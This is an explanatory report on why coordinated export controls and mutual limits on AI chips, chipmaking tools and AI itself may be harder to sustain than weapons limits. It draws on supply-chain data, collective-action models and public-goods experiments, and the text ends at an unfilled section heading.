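# Why international limits on AI and semiconductors are harder to sustain than limits on weapons

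## What is being limited, and why suppliers must act together

Governments sometimes agree to limit a technology, either by refusing to sell it to a third country or by restricting what they build and use themselves. The best-known agreements concern weapons. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It has since tried to build a similar arrangement for the hardware that runs artificial intelligence (AI), and diplomats have begun to discuss limits on AI itself. Chips and AI have military uses, but most of their customers are civilian. A common argument is that this makes limits on them harder to sustain than limits on weapons, because a country that complies gives up a lot of civilian trade to any country that doesn't.

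### Degrees of dual use

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Almost all technology fits this definition. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe observe that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so they treat dual use as a matter of degree.

A technology is weapons-specific if its main value is military and it has little civilian market. Long-range ballistic missiles are near this end of the scale. Similar rockets serve as space launchers, but such rockets do little besides strike distant targets and put things in orbit, and hardly anyone except governments wants a missile. Older-generation computer chips are at the other end. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, lists cars, factory automation and consumer devices among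 their uses, alongside weapons and surveillance systems.

AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run AI models, are close to the civilian end. The satellite navigation system GPS began as a defence project and later became a consumer product. In AI, by contrast, companies make most of the advances and armed forces adapt them, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023). Ukraine's forces, for instance, use image-reading software to search drone footage for Russian troops. Washington's case for restricting commercial chips rests on this military use of commercial technology. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* cites Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which seeks to turn commercial advances in chips and AI to military use.

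Much more money is at stake in chips than in arms exports. *The Latest News In Lithography* (LaPedus) reports industry figures of $795.6 billion for world chip sales in 2025 and a forecast of $1.51 trillion for 2026, with AI driving the growth. *Export Controls, Market Structure and International Coordination* (García-Alonso and Hartley, 1999) reports that the thirty leading arms exporters delivered about $113 billion of weapons in the five years from 1993 to 1997, at 1990 prices. The comparison is crude because the figures are decades apart, arms exports leave out what armies buy at home, and nobody proposes to restrict most chips, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

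### Who makes an AI chip

Producing an AI chip takes three kinds of company. A designer draws up the circuit, a chipmaker manufactures it, and a toolmaker supplies the chipmaker's machines. The trade-credit insurer Atradius names the leaders in 2026 as Nvidia in the United States for design, TSMC in Taiwan for making the most advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that print them. The House Select Committee on the CCP estimates that ASML and four other toolmakers, Tokyo Electron in Japan and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, together hold 80–85 percent of the equipment market. Chipmakers worldwide bought $40.53 billion of equipment in the second quarter of 2026, according to the industry association SEMI (2026).

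Different countries lead at different steps. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer with ultraviolet light. Only ASML builds the most advanced generation, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), while ASML and Japan's Nikon both build the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) generation. Dutch suppliers held 79 percent of the whole lithography market in 2024 and Japanese suppliers 17 percent, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. American firms lead in machines that coat the wafer with thin films (61 percent) and machines that carve the pattern by dry etching (59 percent), with Japanese firms second in both. Two Japanese companies made 96 percent of the machines that spread light-sensitive material on the wafer before printing, according to data from about 2021 described in Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*.

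Each of these is a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that only a few firms or countries can perform. Even ASML depends on chokepoints further up. It makes only about 15 percent of the parts in an EUV machine, according to the market-research firm TrendForce (2025), and it buys its optics from a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT. ASML warned in its annual report for 2024 that without Zeiss it would in effect have to stop doing business.

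A chip factory needs every one of these machines, so in principle a single government with a true monopoly could block advanced production. This is difficult for Washington because the tightest monopoly is Dutch, and at the steps where American firms lead, Japanese and increasingly Chinese firms make rival machines. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a US official who conceded after the 2022 rules that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

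Which machines suppliers restrict also matters. They have kept EUV machines out of China, but several hundred DUV machines are already there. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms are starting to make near-frontier chips with them.

### Refusing to sell, and agreeing to abstain

An export control is a national rule that bans the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence for it. In supplier denial, the countries that make a technology coordinate these rules so that none of them sells it to a third country. Only the sellers have to agree, so denying chipmaking equipment to China does not require China's consent. The sellers of that equipment are chiefly the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, while Germany, South Korea and Taiwan hold other chokepoints. CoCom, the committee through which the United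 States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, was also a supplier-denial arrangement.

Mutual restraint is a limit that rivals accept on their own possession, development or use of a technology. The superpowers' treaties on long-range missiles are the standard example. A comparable limit on advanced AI would need both the United States and China to agree, even if all the equipment sellers acted together.

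A country that joins in supplier denial loses sales but may go on using the technology as it likes, whereas a country that accepts mutual restraint may have to give up some of the technology itself, including its civilian benefits. Mutual restraint also requires much more intrusive monitoring, because rivals must find out what goes on inside each other's laboratories and data centres, while sellers need only find out where shipments end up. Evidence about one arrangement should therefore be applied to the other only with care, but writers on AI policy often fail to distinguish the two.

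Export controls and negotiated limits can work together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, argues that keeping export controls in place preserves suppliers' option to use their hold on chips for other purposes. They might, for example, offer a rival chips in return for accepting limits.

### Why sellers undercut each other

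The philosopher David Hume described the basic problem in the eighteenth century, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Two neighbours who share a wet meadow can easily agree to drain it, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand neighbours will probably never manage it, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

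The drained meadow is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not contribute. The neighbours face a collective-action problem because all would gain if all cooperated, but each gains by not cooperating. A neighbour who stays at home while the others drain the meadow, then grazes his cows there, is free riding.

Suppose the American, Dutch and Japanese governments all believe that China's access to a certain machine endangers them. Keeping the machine out of China is a public good among the three, and each pays for it in lost sales, which can be large. In 2024 China accounted for as much as 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36 percent of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to committee figures in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). A government free rides when it gains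 security from the others' restraint while its own firms keep selling.

A supplier that stays out of an export control often does more harm than simply failing to contribute. It undoes other suppliers' restraint by backfilling, which means taking over the sales they have given up. García-Alonso and Hartley see this as the main difference between export controls and environmental problems such as global warming, which otherwise look much alike. Exporting firms compete for the same customers, so one government's restraint can directly raise the profits of another country's firms.

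Whether backfilling is possible depends on foreign availability, meaning the buyer's ability to get an equivalent product from a country outside the agreement, including its own. The US test for this is in *Part 768*, a rule of BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. Officials ask whether the buyer can actually obtain an item of comparable quality from a non-American source, in quantities large enough to make the US control ineffective. If so, the government must lift the national-security control or grant the licence at issue, unless the President overrides the finding. A President who does so must then negotiate with the other source countries to close off the supply. Partial availability is less clear-cut. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a study for Congress, notes that a control that only partly cuts off supply may still raise the price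 the buyer pays.

Advanced chipmaking equipment has few suppliers, closer to Hume's two neighbours than to his thousand. This is encouraging for chip controls, since García-Alonso and Hartley suggest that small numbers of sellers might agree more easily. The free-rider problem nearly disappears for EUV machines because ASML is the only seller. No other company can replace the sales it gives up, and the Dutch government cannot rely on others to impose the limit because its own decision settles the outcome. Chinese makers of DUV machines are advancing, but TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026) finds no near-term threat to ASML from them. Free riding is more likely in etching and deposition, where several countries make competing machines. The fragility of a limit therefore depends on how many others could make the sale, as well as on the product's civilian value.

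### Three reasons a limit may fail

This report tests the claim that limits on AI, advanced chips and chipmaking machines are harder to sustain than limits on weapons, because most of the value of these technologies is civilian. People who make this claim are usually thinking of free riding. But limits also fail because the parties never shared an interest in them, or because nobody can check who is complying, and each of these three problems has a different solution.

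In a free-riding problem, every party prefers restraint by all to restraint by none, but each is still tempted to defect. The parties need assurance that others will comply, a way to share the losses, and penalties for defectors. The US foreign direct product rule is a kind of penalty. It extends American export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or components, and can remove the gain from backfilling when applied to Dutch or Japanese machines. Members of Congress pursued the same end with the MATCH Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) that aims to align allied controls with American ones.

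A government without a shared interest may doubt that the buyer's progress is dangerous, or think the danger too small to justify the loss. In García-Alonso and Hartley's model, each government attaches its own weight to security, and a government that gives it zero weight wants exactly what its exporting firm wants. Better monitoring does not help with such a government, because it has made no promise that could be checked. Those who want the limit have to persuade, pay or threaten it, or else shorten the list to items that everyone considers dangerous.

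Checking compliance is a third difficulty, and it can defeat an agreement even when the parties agree on the danger and intend to comply. Vaynman and Volpe trace it to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely a country uses it across its armed forces and civilian economy. If the two uses look alike, inspectors must look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Penalties do not help if nobody can identify the violator. The parties need either better ways of checking that do not reveal too much, or to limit something easier to observe.

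Vaynman and Volpe go further and challenge the usual form of the claim, arguing that dual use obstructs arms control only through these information problems. If they are right, a very valuable civilian technology could still be fairly easy to limit, provided outsiders could see what a country was doing with it.

The three are hard to tell apart in practice. A free rider would sign an agreement that bound every supplier and that everyone was certain to obey, and so would a government worried only about cheating by others. A government with no interest in the limit would refuse. Sales figures are not enough to tell which kind of government allowed the sales. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that non-American toolmakers earned substantially more from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened the rules on American toolmakers. Some of that was probably backfilling, but the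 committee accused no toolmaker of breaking any law, and a government that simply disagreed with Washington about the danger would have allowed the same sales. Stockpiling makes the figures even harder to interpret. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* shows that the American firms' Chinese revenue also grew, most likely because customers were buying ahead of future controls.

No single kind of evidence can settle the matter. Formal models show what follows from assumptions about profit and security, but not whether governments fit those assumptions. Experiments and opinion surveys test how real people respond to simplified versions of the problem. Comparisons of past agreements can show whether limits on civilian-heavy technologies have fared worse, although the cases are few and differ in many ways at once. The Cold War embargo provides four decades of evidence on a supplier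 coalition under strain, while trade and company data show who lost sales but rarely why. The record of chip controls and AI diplomacy up to December 2026 is the most direct evidence, but it covers the shortest period.

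## Models of restraint among competing suppliers

The economist Mancur Olson turned Hume's point about the meadow into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and others have since extended it to alliances, the arms trade and dual-use exports. Their models help show when a large civilian market makes a limit harder to sustain and when it makes no difference.

### Olson's theory and the largest member's burden

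Someone who contributes to a public good pays the full cost of the contribution but gets only part of the benefit. In a very large group this part is so small that usually nobody contributes voluntarily, which is why states levy taxes and unions demand compulsory membership. A small group does better, since one member may value the good enough to supply some of it alone. But the group still gets less than it would like, because each member stops contributing once the next unit costs more than that member would gain from it, even if the whole group would gain far more than the cost.

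*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applies this reasoning to military spending. Two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, face a common enemy and pay the same price for defence, but Big Atlantis values defence more. Each would buy some on its own. Once they become allies, each country's forces protect both. In the simplest version of the model, Big Atlantis buys as much as it would have bought alone. This gives Little Atlantis more defence than it would have bought alone, so it buys nothing. In a more realistic version, the free protection leaves Little Atlantis better off, and it spends some of the gain on defence, but still less than its proportional share.

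Olson and Zeckhauser tested the prediction on the fourteen NATO members with armed forces in 1964. They ranked the countries by national income and by the share of income they spent on defence, and found a correlation of 0.49 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The United States spent 9 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, was an exception at 7.7 percent. Olson and Zeckhauser cite its campaign against the independence movement in Angola as military spending that serves a purely national goal but may incidentally strengthen the alliance. The evidence is weak because it covers only fourteen countries in one year, and the United States also had reasons outside Europe to keep large forces.

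"Large" in this theory means placing a high value on the common good. If two allies are equally rich but one worries more about the enemy, that ally carries more than its share. For export controls, the theory implies that the government most alarmed by the buyer will give up the most sales relative to what it gains. Zeckhauser later gave the example of the oil cartel OPEC, which is a closer parallel to export controls than armies are because its members also contribute by selling less. When OPEC had to cut production to keep the oil price high, Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts.

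### When one sale undoes the rest

An ally that spends nothing on defence leaves the other allies' forces intact, but a supplier that backfills can cancel the other suppliers' restraint. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods whose supply is not simply the sum of individual contributions. Under his weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each member forges one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides.

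Hirshleifer found that groups undersupply a public good much less severely under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and more severely under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a member who shirks cannot count on anyone else to make up for it. Hirshleifer used this to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

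Export controls follow the weakest-link rule if the danger depends on the best machine that anyone sells. García-Alonso and Hartley defend this assumption by arguing that many weak computers can't replace one supercomputer that can simulate a nuclear experiment. The assumption probably fits lithography machines better than AI chips. A data centre combines thousands of chips, so a buyer can partly compensate for weaker chips by buying more of them, and each additional sale does some harm.

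Hirshleifer's result is encouraging for suppliers trying to deny a buyer a machine, but only while all of them comply. The first supplier to sell destroys the whole benefit of the refusal, including its own share, so it has a strong reason to hold back. Once one supplier has sold the machine, the others protect nothing by refusing and may as well sell too.

### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers and assumes that harms add up. Suppose n suppliers can each make one sale per period to the same rival. Each sale earns the seller c and harms every supplier, including the seller, by h.

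Suppose each of n suppliers can earn a profit c by selling, and each sale does harm h to every supplier, including the seller. A supplier then gains by selling whenever c exceeds h. If everyone sells, each supplier ends up with c − nh, and if nobody sells, each gets zero, so joint restraint is better for all of them as long as c is below nh. When c lies between h and nh, the suppliers face a collective-action problem known as a prisoner's dilemma.

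If the suppliers meet only once, they all sell. If they meet repeatedly, each may hold back for fear of what the others will do later. Suppose that any breach ends cooperation for good. A supplier that breaks ranks gains c − h today, but loses nh − c in every later period. How much this deters it depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight it puts on the next period relative to the present one. A government with a discount factor near 1 cares about the future almost as much as the present, and one with a discount factor near 0 cares only about today. Restraint holds if today's gain is no greater than the discounted value of all the later losses:

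c − h ≤ δ(nh − c) / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (c − h) / ((n − 1)h).

With three suppliers and a harm of 2, the results are as follows.

| Profit from a sale (c) | Position of each supplier | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loses by selling, even if the others abstain | Any |
| 3 | Tempted to sell, but prefers joint restraint | 1/4 |
| 4 | Tempted to sell, but prefers joint restraint | 1/2 |
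| 5 | Tempted to sell, but prefers joint restraint | 3/4 |
| 7 | Better off if everyone sells than if nobody does | None is high enough |

A bigger civilian market raises c. When c is between 2 and 6, raising it makes free riding more tempting, so governments must be more patient to resist. Above 6, the suppliers no longer share an interest in the limit.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to h. In this model, a machine that earns ten times as much as a missile component is no harder to control if its makers also think it ten times as dangerous. Civilian value therefore makes limits fragile only if civilian sales raise profit proportionally more than they raise danger. This is plausible for chips that go into cars, but less obvious for the most advanced AI chips, since a buyer can use the same chip for civilian or military purposes.

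In the formula, restraint also becomes easier as the number of suppliers grows. Each extra supplier adds another harmful sale if cooperation collapses, so everyone has more to lose. But this result assumes that every supplier notices every breach and trusts the others to comply, which becomes less realistic in a larger group.

Governments' patience can also change. Smith and Udis (2001), in *New Challenges to Arms Export Control*, describe how Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the later discovery of its secret nuclear weapons programme made suppliers more willing to give up sales for security, but the effect wore off. They see the same short-sightedness in the United States, where the government attends to one goal after another, and in France, which they say has often put immediate economic interests first.

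### Paying allies and punishing them

Suppliers seldom feel equally threatened. Suppose that each sale earns the seller 4 but harms the leading state by 5 and each of its two allies by 1. The leader would lose 1 by selling, so it abstains even without an agreement. An ally gains 3 by selling, so both allies sell. Repeated dealings do not lead the allies to restrain themselves, because each ends up with 2 when both sell and with nothing when neither does, so they have no reason to fear the end of cooperation.

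Each ally's sale still does the group more harm than good, because it earns the ally 4 but costs the three countries a total of 7. The leader and an ally could therefore strike a bargain, since the ally will give up its sale for a payment of at least 3 and the leader would pay up to 5 to prevent it. A penalty of at least 3 would also lead the ally to give up the sale.

Payments and penalties divide the burden differently. With neither, the leader loses 10 from the two sales. If it pays each ally 3 not to sell, the allies are slightly better off and the leader's loss falls to 6. If it threatens a penalty and both allies obey, the leader loses nothing and each ally gives up the 2 it had. The leader will therefore prefer to threaten, and its allies will prefer to be paid, even when they all agree that the sales should stop.

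Hausken and Plumper (1997) write in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* that a group may obtain a public good as a by-product if someone ties a private good to it. Olson calls such an inducement a selective incentive. For example, Smith and Udis report that the promise of space cooperation with the United States encouraged Russia to comply with restrictions on missile exports.

Olson's logic applies most strongly when nobody can exclude those who don't contribute from the common benefit. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, credit the political scientist Joanne Gowa with the objection that many products of international cooperation are private goods, which members can withhold. China, for instance, had to wait years for the benefits of membership in the World Trade Organization. Gowa (1989) is more guarded in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*,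 where she attributes the challenge to the public-goods assumption to critics of an existing theory and argues that they overstate their case.

The security benefit of export controls is hard to withhold from states that do not take part. Stone and colleagues make the same point about NATO. France lost little security when Charles de Gaulle withdrew it from the alliance's military cooperation, because the United States could not practically stop protecting it. But a leading state can withhold other things, such as components, technology or access to its market, and the foreign direct product rule gives Washington one way to do so.

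This also helps answer Olson and Zeckhauser's doubt about threats against small allies. A large ally's threat to stop contributing is not very credible, because that ally values the common good most and would hurt itself. Threatening to expel the small ally would be no better if expulsion strengthened the enemy. In the illustration, the leader could hardly threaten to start selling, since it would lose by it. A threat to cut off components is more credible because the leader can carry it out and still keep the embargo in place.

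Hausken and Plumper observe that excluding a country requires a political decision, monitoring and enforcement, and they cite Gowa's point that costly enforcement is itself a public good. A country that stops trading with a violator bears the loss, while every member benefits from the deterrent, so members may free ride on punishment as well as on restraint.

Stone and colleagues included the loss from excluding states in a repeated model in which a leading state proposes how much each partner should contribute. A very dominant leader forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute heavily, while a weaker leader forms a broader one whose members contribute less. An arrangement limited to the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would be a narrow coalition, which is adequate if those three control the supply but leaves any other capable supplier free to sell.

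An outside supplier can ruin the bargain. If it can fill the whole order, the leader suffers the harm of 5 whether or not its ally sells, so it has no reason to pay the ally to give up the sale. The ally also now wants 4 instead of 3, because giving up the sale no longer spares it the harm of 1.

Partial foreign availability can have the same effect. Let p be the chance that an outsider takes the order if the ally refuses it. The leader would pay at most 5(1 − p) for the refusal, and the ally would accept no less than 3 + p. They can agree only if p is one third or less. If p is one half, the leader would pay at most 2.5 and the ally would require at least 3.5, so they would not reach a deal even though a refusal would stop the sale half the time.

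### Formal models of the arms trade

The buyer in the illustration is passive. Levine and Smith (1995), in *The arms trade and arms control*, model a few suppliers who weigh profit against security and many buyers who compare themselves with regional rivals. This rivalry makes restraint harder for suppliers. In an example from García-Alonso and Hartley, if one supplier sells India an advanced computer, Pakistan will pay more for one, and other suppliers will be more tempted to sell it one.

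Levine and Smith used their model to assess a cartel of suppliers that would tax arms exports and distribute the proceeds to the buying countries. Such payments might answer a complaint, described by Smith and Udis, that supplier groups are cartels meant to keep prices high and preserve their members' military dominance. *The Arms Trade Game* (Levine and Smith, 2000) uses a later version of the model to compare arrangements ranging from an uncontrolled market to a common defence policy.

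Buyers can also respond to a limit by making the product themselves. Levine and Smith (2000), in *Arms Export Controls and Proliferation*, study a country deciding whether to make an irreversible investment in its own production. Export controls can calm a regional arms race, but they can also make this investment more attractive. A successful embargo may therefore help create a new supplier outside the embargo, which later makes it ineffective. The risk is probably greater for technologies with large civilian markets, because a new producer of chips or machines can recover its investment from civilian customers as well as its own armed forces.

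García-Alonso and Hartley look more closely at competition between the sellers. In their model, two governments each have one exporting firm, and each firm can sell a high-quality or a low-quality version of a product. A government's welfare is its firm's profit plus its concern for security multiplied by the level of security, which falls with the highest quality that either firm exports. Two levels of concern are critical:

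- Joint threshold = (profit if both sell high quality − profit if both sell low quality) / quality difference
- Solo threshold = (profit if only its own firm sells high quality − profit if both sell low quality) / quality difference

The solo threshold is higher because a firm earns more as the only seller of the better product than when a competitor sells it too. A government whose concern is below the joint threshold prefers that both firms sell the better version. One whose concern is between the thresholds prefers joint restraint but will free ride by selling if the other holds back.

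If both governments are above the solo threshold, neither wants to be the first to sell, but each will sell if it expects the other to, since the damage will be done anyway. The outcome is stable if both restrict sales or if neither does. Both governments prefer that both restrict, but García-Alonso and Hartley cannot predict which outcome will occur. A coalition can therefore fail because its members lack confidence in each other, even if none of them wants to cheat.

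A government's promise to restrain its firm does little to convince other governments, because it has reason to make that promise whether or not it intends to comply. Its firm profits if the promise persuades another government to restrain a competitor. The problem would be smaller if each firm had captive customers, because then it would gain nothing from the other's restraint. By this reasoning, coordination should be easier between ASML and an American maker of etching machines, whose products do different jobs, than between two makers of etching machines.

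In this model, joint restraint is less likely when there are more suppliers, because one defector does as much damage as many. If each of the other suppliers independently has a 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all comply is 81 percent with two others and 39 percent with nine. Doubts about whether the other governments care also make restraint less likely, so a government that does care benefits from making this known. García-Alonso and Hartley see agreed lists of controlled goods partly as a way for governments to show that they care.

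They also find a reason for optimism about less advanced suppliers. Firms that sell cheaper, lower-quality products earn more if their quality stays somewhat below the market leader's. When the leaders lower the quality of their exports, these firms may lower theirs too, even if their governments don't care about security. But this assumes that the firms want to stay at the cheap end of the market. A firm trying to catch up with its government's help would see the leaders' restraint as an opportunity.

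### Adding civilian buyers at home

A government that restricts missile exports does not have to consider consumers at home, because they don't buy missiles. García-Alonso (2003), in *National-security export quality restrictions in segmented and non-segmented markets*, examines export restrictions on a product that domestic consumers also buy. Her model has two countries with one firm each, and both firms sell in both countries. One government lets its firm export only a reduced-quality version of the product, such as a slower computer, but does not limit what the firm sells at home. The foreign firm faces no restriction.

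Suppose first that the foreign firm can charge different prices in the two countries. The restriction then affects only the foreign market. The restricted firm loses export profits, and its customers at home pay the same as before. The government imposes the restriction if it values the added security more than the lost profit.

If buyers can shop across borders, the foreign firm has to charge the same price everywhere. The control weakens its competitor abroad, so it raises that price. The restricted firm can then charge more at home too, so domestic buyers pay more for both products. García-Alonso shows that the government needs a stronger security motive to introduce the control in this case, because it must count the loss to its own consumers. It is less likely to introduce the control if it gives those consumers more weight.

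This is one way civilian demand can make a government less willing to restrict exports, apart from the profits on those exports. García-Alonso does not measure the size of this effect, and notes that more evidence is needed on how closely prices for advanced computers move together across countries. Her model also has no limits on production. When advanced chips are scarce, an export ban could have the opposite effect and leave more of them for buyers at home.

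Research policy makes restraint harder. García-Alonso, in *The role of Technology Security in a Model of Trade with Horizontal Differentiation*, assumes that a government can commit to subsidising a firm's research but cannot credibly set an export limit until it knows the results. By then the firm has an improved product and wants to sell it. Garcia-Alonso and Levine (2007), in *Arms Trade and Arms Races*, therefore see benefits in coordinating industrial policy as well as export controls.

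Smith and Udis draw a simpler contrast between limits on a country's own weapons and limits on its exports. A country that agrees not to build a missile-defence system saves the cost of building it, while a country that refuses an export order loses money. Like export restraint, mutual restraint on AI may not save money, because it could mean giving up civilian benefits.

### Companies, disputed dangers and secret sales

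Most of these models treat a supplier state as one decision-maker, even when they distinguish its firm's profit from its security. Smith and Udis point out that, in practice, companies do the supplying and many operate across borders. The companies bear most of the cost of a control, while the government and armed forces get the benefit. In the United States, this conflict sometimes appears as a dispute over whether the Commerce or State Department should have jurisdiction.

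The balance of influence can change the kind of problem a coalition faces. In the earlier example of three equal suppliers, the profit was 4 and the harm was 2. A government that counts company profits at double their value will act as if the profit were 8, so it will prefer everyone selling to nobody selling. Its foreign partners may accuse it of free riding, but it would not agree to stop selling even if they promised to stop too.

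Disagreement about the danger has the same effect. If one government thinks each sale does a harm of 1 instead of 2, it expects three sales to do a harm of only 3, less than the profit of 4. García-Alonso and Hartley allow for uncertainty about how much another government cares, but they assume that everybody knows how exports affect security. For dual-use technology, the effect of exports on security is often the main point in dispute.

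In a recent model by Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), a technology leader and a laggard each divide their resources between weapons and civilian production. The leader has an incentive to block a dual-use transfer when its technological lead is large, the two countries' output is insecure, and the laggard has a relatively limited capacity to absorb advanced technology. Two allies who judge any of these conditions differently could reasonably disagree about whether to sell.

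The worked example also assumes that everyone sees a breach at once. Smith and Udis warn that strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move, work poorly when suppliers cannot reliably tell whether others are complying. Suppose the other suppliers discover a secret seller with probability q in each period and retaliate only after they do. With a profit of 4, restraint now requires a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + q). This threshold is 1/2 when detection is certain, 2/3 when q is 1/2, and 4/5 when q is 1/4.

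With a profit of 5, the corresponding thresholds are 3/4, 6/7 and 12/13. High profits and poor detection thus reinforce each other, and detection is likely to be poor where military shipments look like civilian ones. A single false alarm can also destroy an agreement that everyone was obeying if suppliers respond to every suspected breach by ending cooperation for good. A milder response would let the agreement survive the mistake, but it would also deter cheating less.

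## Laboratory experiments and opinion surveys

The models assume that suppliers weigh profit against security and stop cooperating when it no longer benefits them. Economists have tested similar assumptions by paying people to play games with the same structure. The players are mostly students rather than real chip suppliers, but an experimenter can change one incentive at a time and observe the effect, which nobody can do with governments.

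### The common pot

In the standard public-goods game, each member of a group receives an endowment of tokens and divides it between a private account and a common pot. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) gave each player 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A token in the private account earned its owner one cent, while a token in the pot earned a smaller amount for every member, including those who had put in nothing. The marginal per capita return is what each member gets from a contributed token, divided by what the contributor gives up.

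Suppose four people play and the return is 0.30. A player who contributes a token gives up 1 cent and gets back 0.30 cents, while the group as a whole gets 1.20 cents. If the return is 0.75, the player gets back 0.75 cents and the group gets 3 cents. In both cases the group does best if everyone contributes everything, yet each player earns more by contributing nothing. A player who cares only about money should therefore contribute nothing at either return.

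Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared these two returns in groups of four and ten and found that real players behave differently. The experiment had 12 series with 24 ten-round sessions in all, according to Fisher, Isaac and colleagues (1995), in *Heterogenous demand for public goods*. In the final rounds, groups with a return of 0.30 contributed an average of 3.65 percent of their tokens, while groups with a return of 0.75 contributed 26.35 percent.

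A supplier that refuses a sale also contributes to a common pot, since it gives up profit to spare every supplier harm. Its return is the harm it avoids to itself divided by the profit it gives up. If a sale harms each of four suppliers by 2, the return is 0.75 when the profit is 2.67 and 0.30 when the profit is 6.67. A bigger civilian market raises the profit and so lowers the return from restraint, unless it also makes the sale proportionally more dangerous.

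The effect of the return seems to depend on whether the game is repeated. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, had groups of four decide just once how much to contribute, and doubled the return from 0.4 to 0.8. Players contributed between 40 and 50 percent of their endowment at both returns. With the endowment held constant, the higher return changed contributions by −0.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0). It didn't change what players expected of each other either.

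If governments behave at all similarly, a large civilian market may gradually weaken an agreement more than prevent one, as members see what the others are doing and reconsider. But the single-decision result may not hold for every kind of choice. Struwe and colleagues cite two studies in which cooperation rose strongly with its rewards. Both used one-off prisoner's dilemmas, where players can only cooperate or defect. A decision to license or refuse a particular machine looks more like that choice than like dividing a hundred tokens.

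### Larger groups

Olson's theory suggests that larger groups should contribute less. Isaac and Walker found no statistical support for this when each member's return stayed the same. Groups of ten contributed less than groups of four only when the larger size reduced that return.

Ten is not a very large group, so Isaac and colleagues tested groups of 40 and 100. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students. To save money, they rewarded most of the students with course credit, worth up to three points on the final grade. At a return of 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the small groups. At 0.75, group size made no clear difference. Raising the return from 0.30 to 0.75 had no visible effect in the large groups, although groups of 40 contributed less when the return was only 0.03.

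One possible explanation is that large groups have more to gain. At a return of 0.30, a token produces a total of 1.2 cents for a group of four and 30 cents for a group of 100. Similarly, extra suppliers in the worked example increased everyone's loss from a collapse of cooperation.

This shouldn't reassure anyone who wants to build a large coalition of chip suppliers, because a single seller with enough capacity can undo the restraint of all the others. In these games, each token adds to the pot regardless of what the other players do, and one player among 100 who contributes nothing hardly matters.

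### Players with unequal stakes

Allied governments do not all see the same danger or face the same losses. Fisher and colleagues formed ten groups of four in which two players had a return of 0.30 on each token contributed to the group and two had a return of 0.75, then swapped the roles after ten rounds. The players with more to gain contributed more on average in every round. Strong free riders, who contributed less than a third of their tokens, made up 37.5 percent of the players with more to gain and 87.5 percent of those with less to gain.

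This is what we would expect from Olson's theory. Fisher and colleagues also looked for a "poisoning of the well", in which reluctant players lead willing ones to contribute less, and found no strong evidence of it. However, the players knew only their own returns and the group's total contribution. The US government can often see which ally is still selling, and may resent it more.

Inequality can also take the form of unequal resources. In *The Impact of Resource Inequality on Cooperative Behavior in Social Dilemmas* (2025), groups whose members had endowments of 40 and 20 contributed 55 percent of what they had, while groups whose members all had 20 contributed 74 percent. The unequal groups had more to give, however, and the absolute amounts contributed to the public good, about 33 and 29, did not differ significantly.

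Whether such differences do harm depends on how contributions turn into results. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, tested this with more than 1,600 participants, varying their endowments and how much each contribution was worth to the group. When the reward grew steadily with contributions, pairs did best if the player whose contributions were worth more also had the larger endowment, and worse if that player had the smaller one.

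The result changed when a pair got its reward only if contributions reached a fixed threshold. Unequal endowments then lowered the total payoff, whichever player was more productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that the players disagree about what is fair. The richer player may want both to give the same amount, while the poorer one may want both to give the same proportion of their endowments. Suppliers could disagree in a similar way if an embargo works only once nearly all sales stop. A country with a few large toolmakers and a country with many small ones could agree on the goal but disagree about whether to give up equal amounts of sales or equal shares of revenue.

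### A disaster at an unknown point

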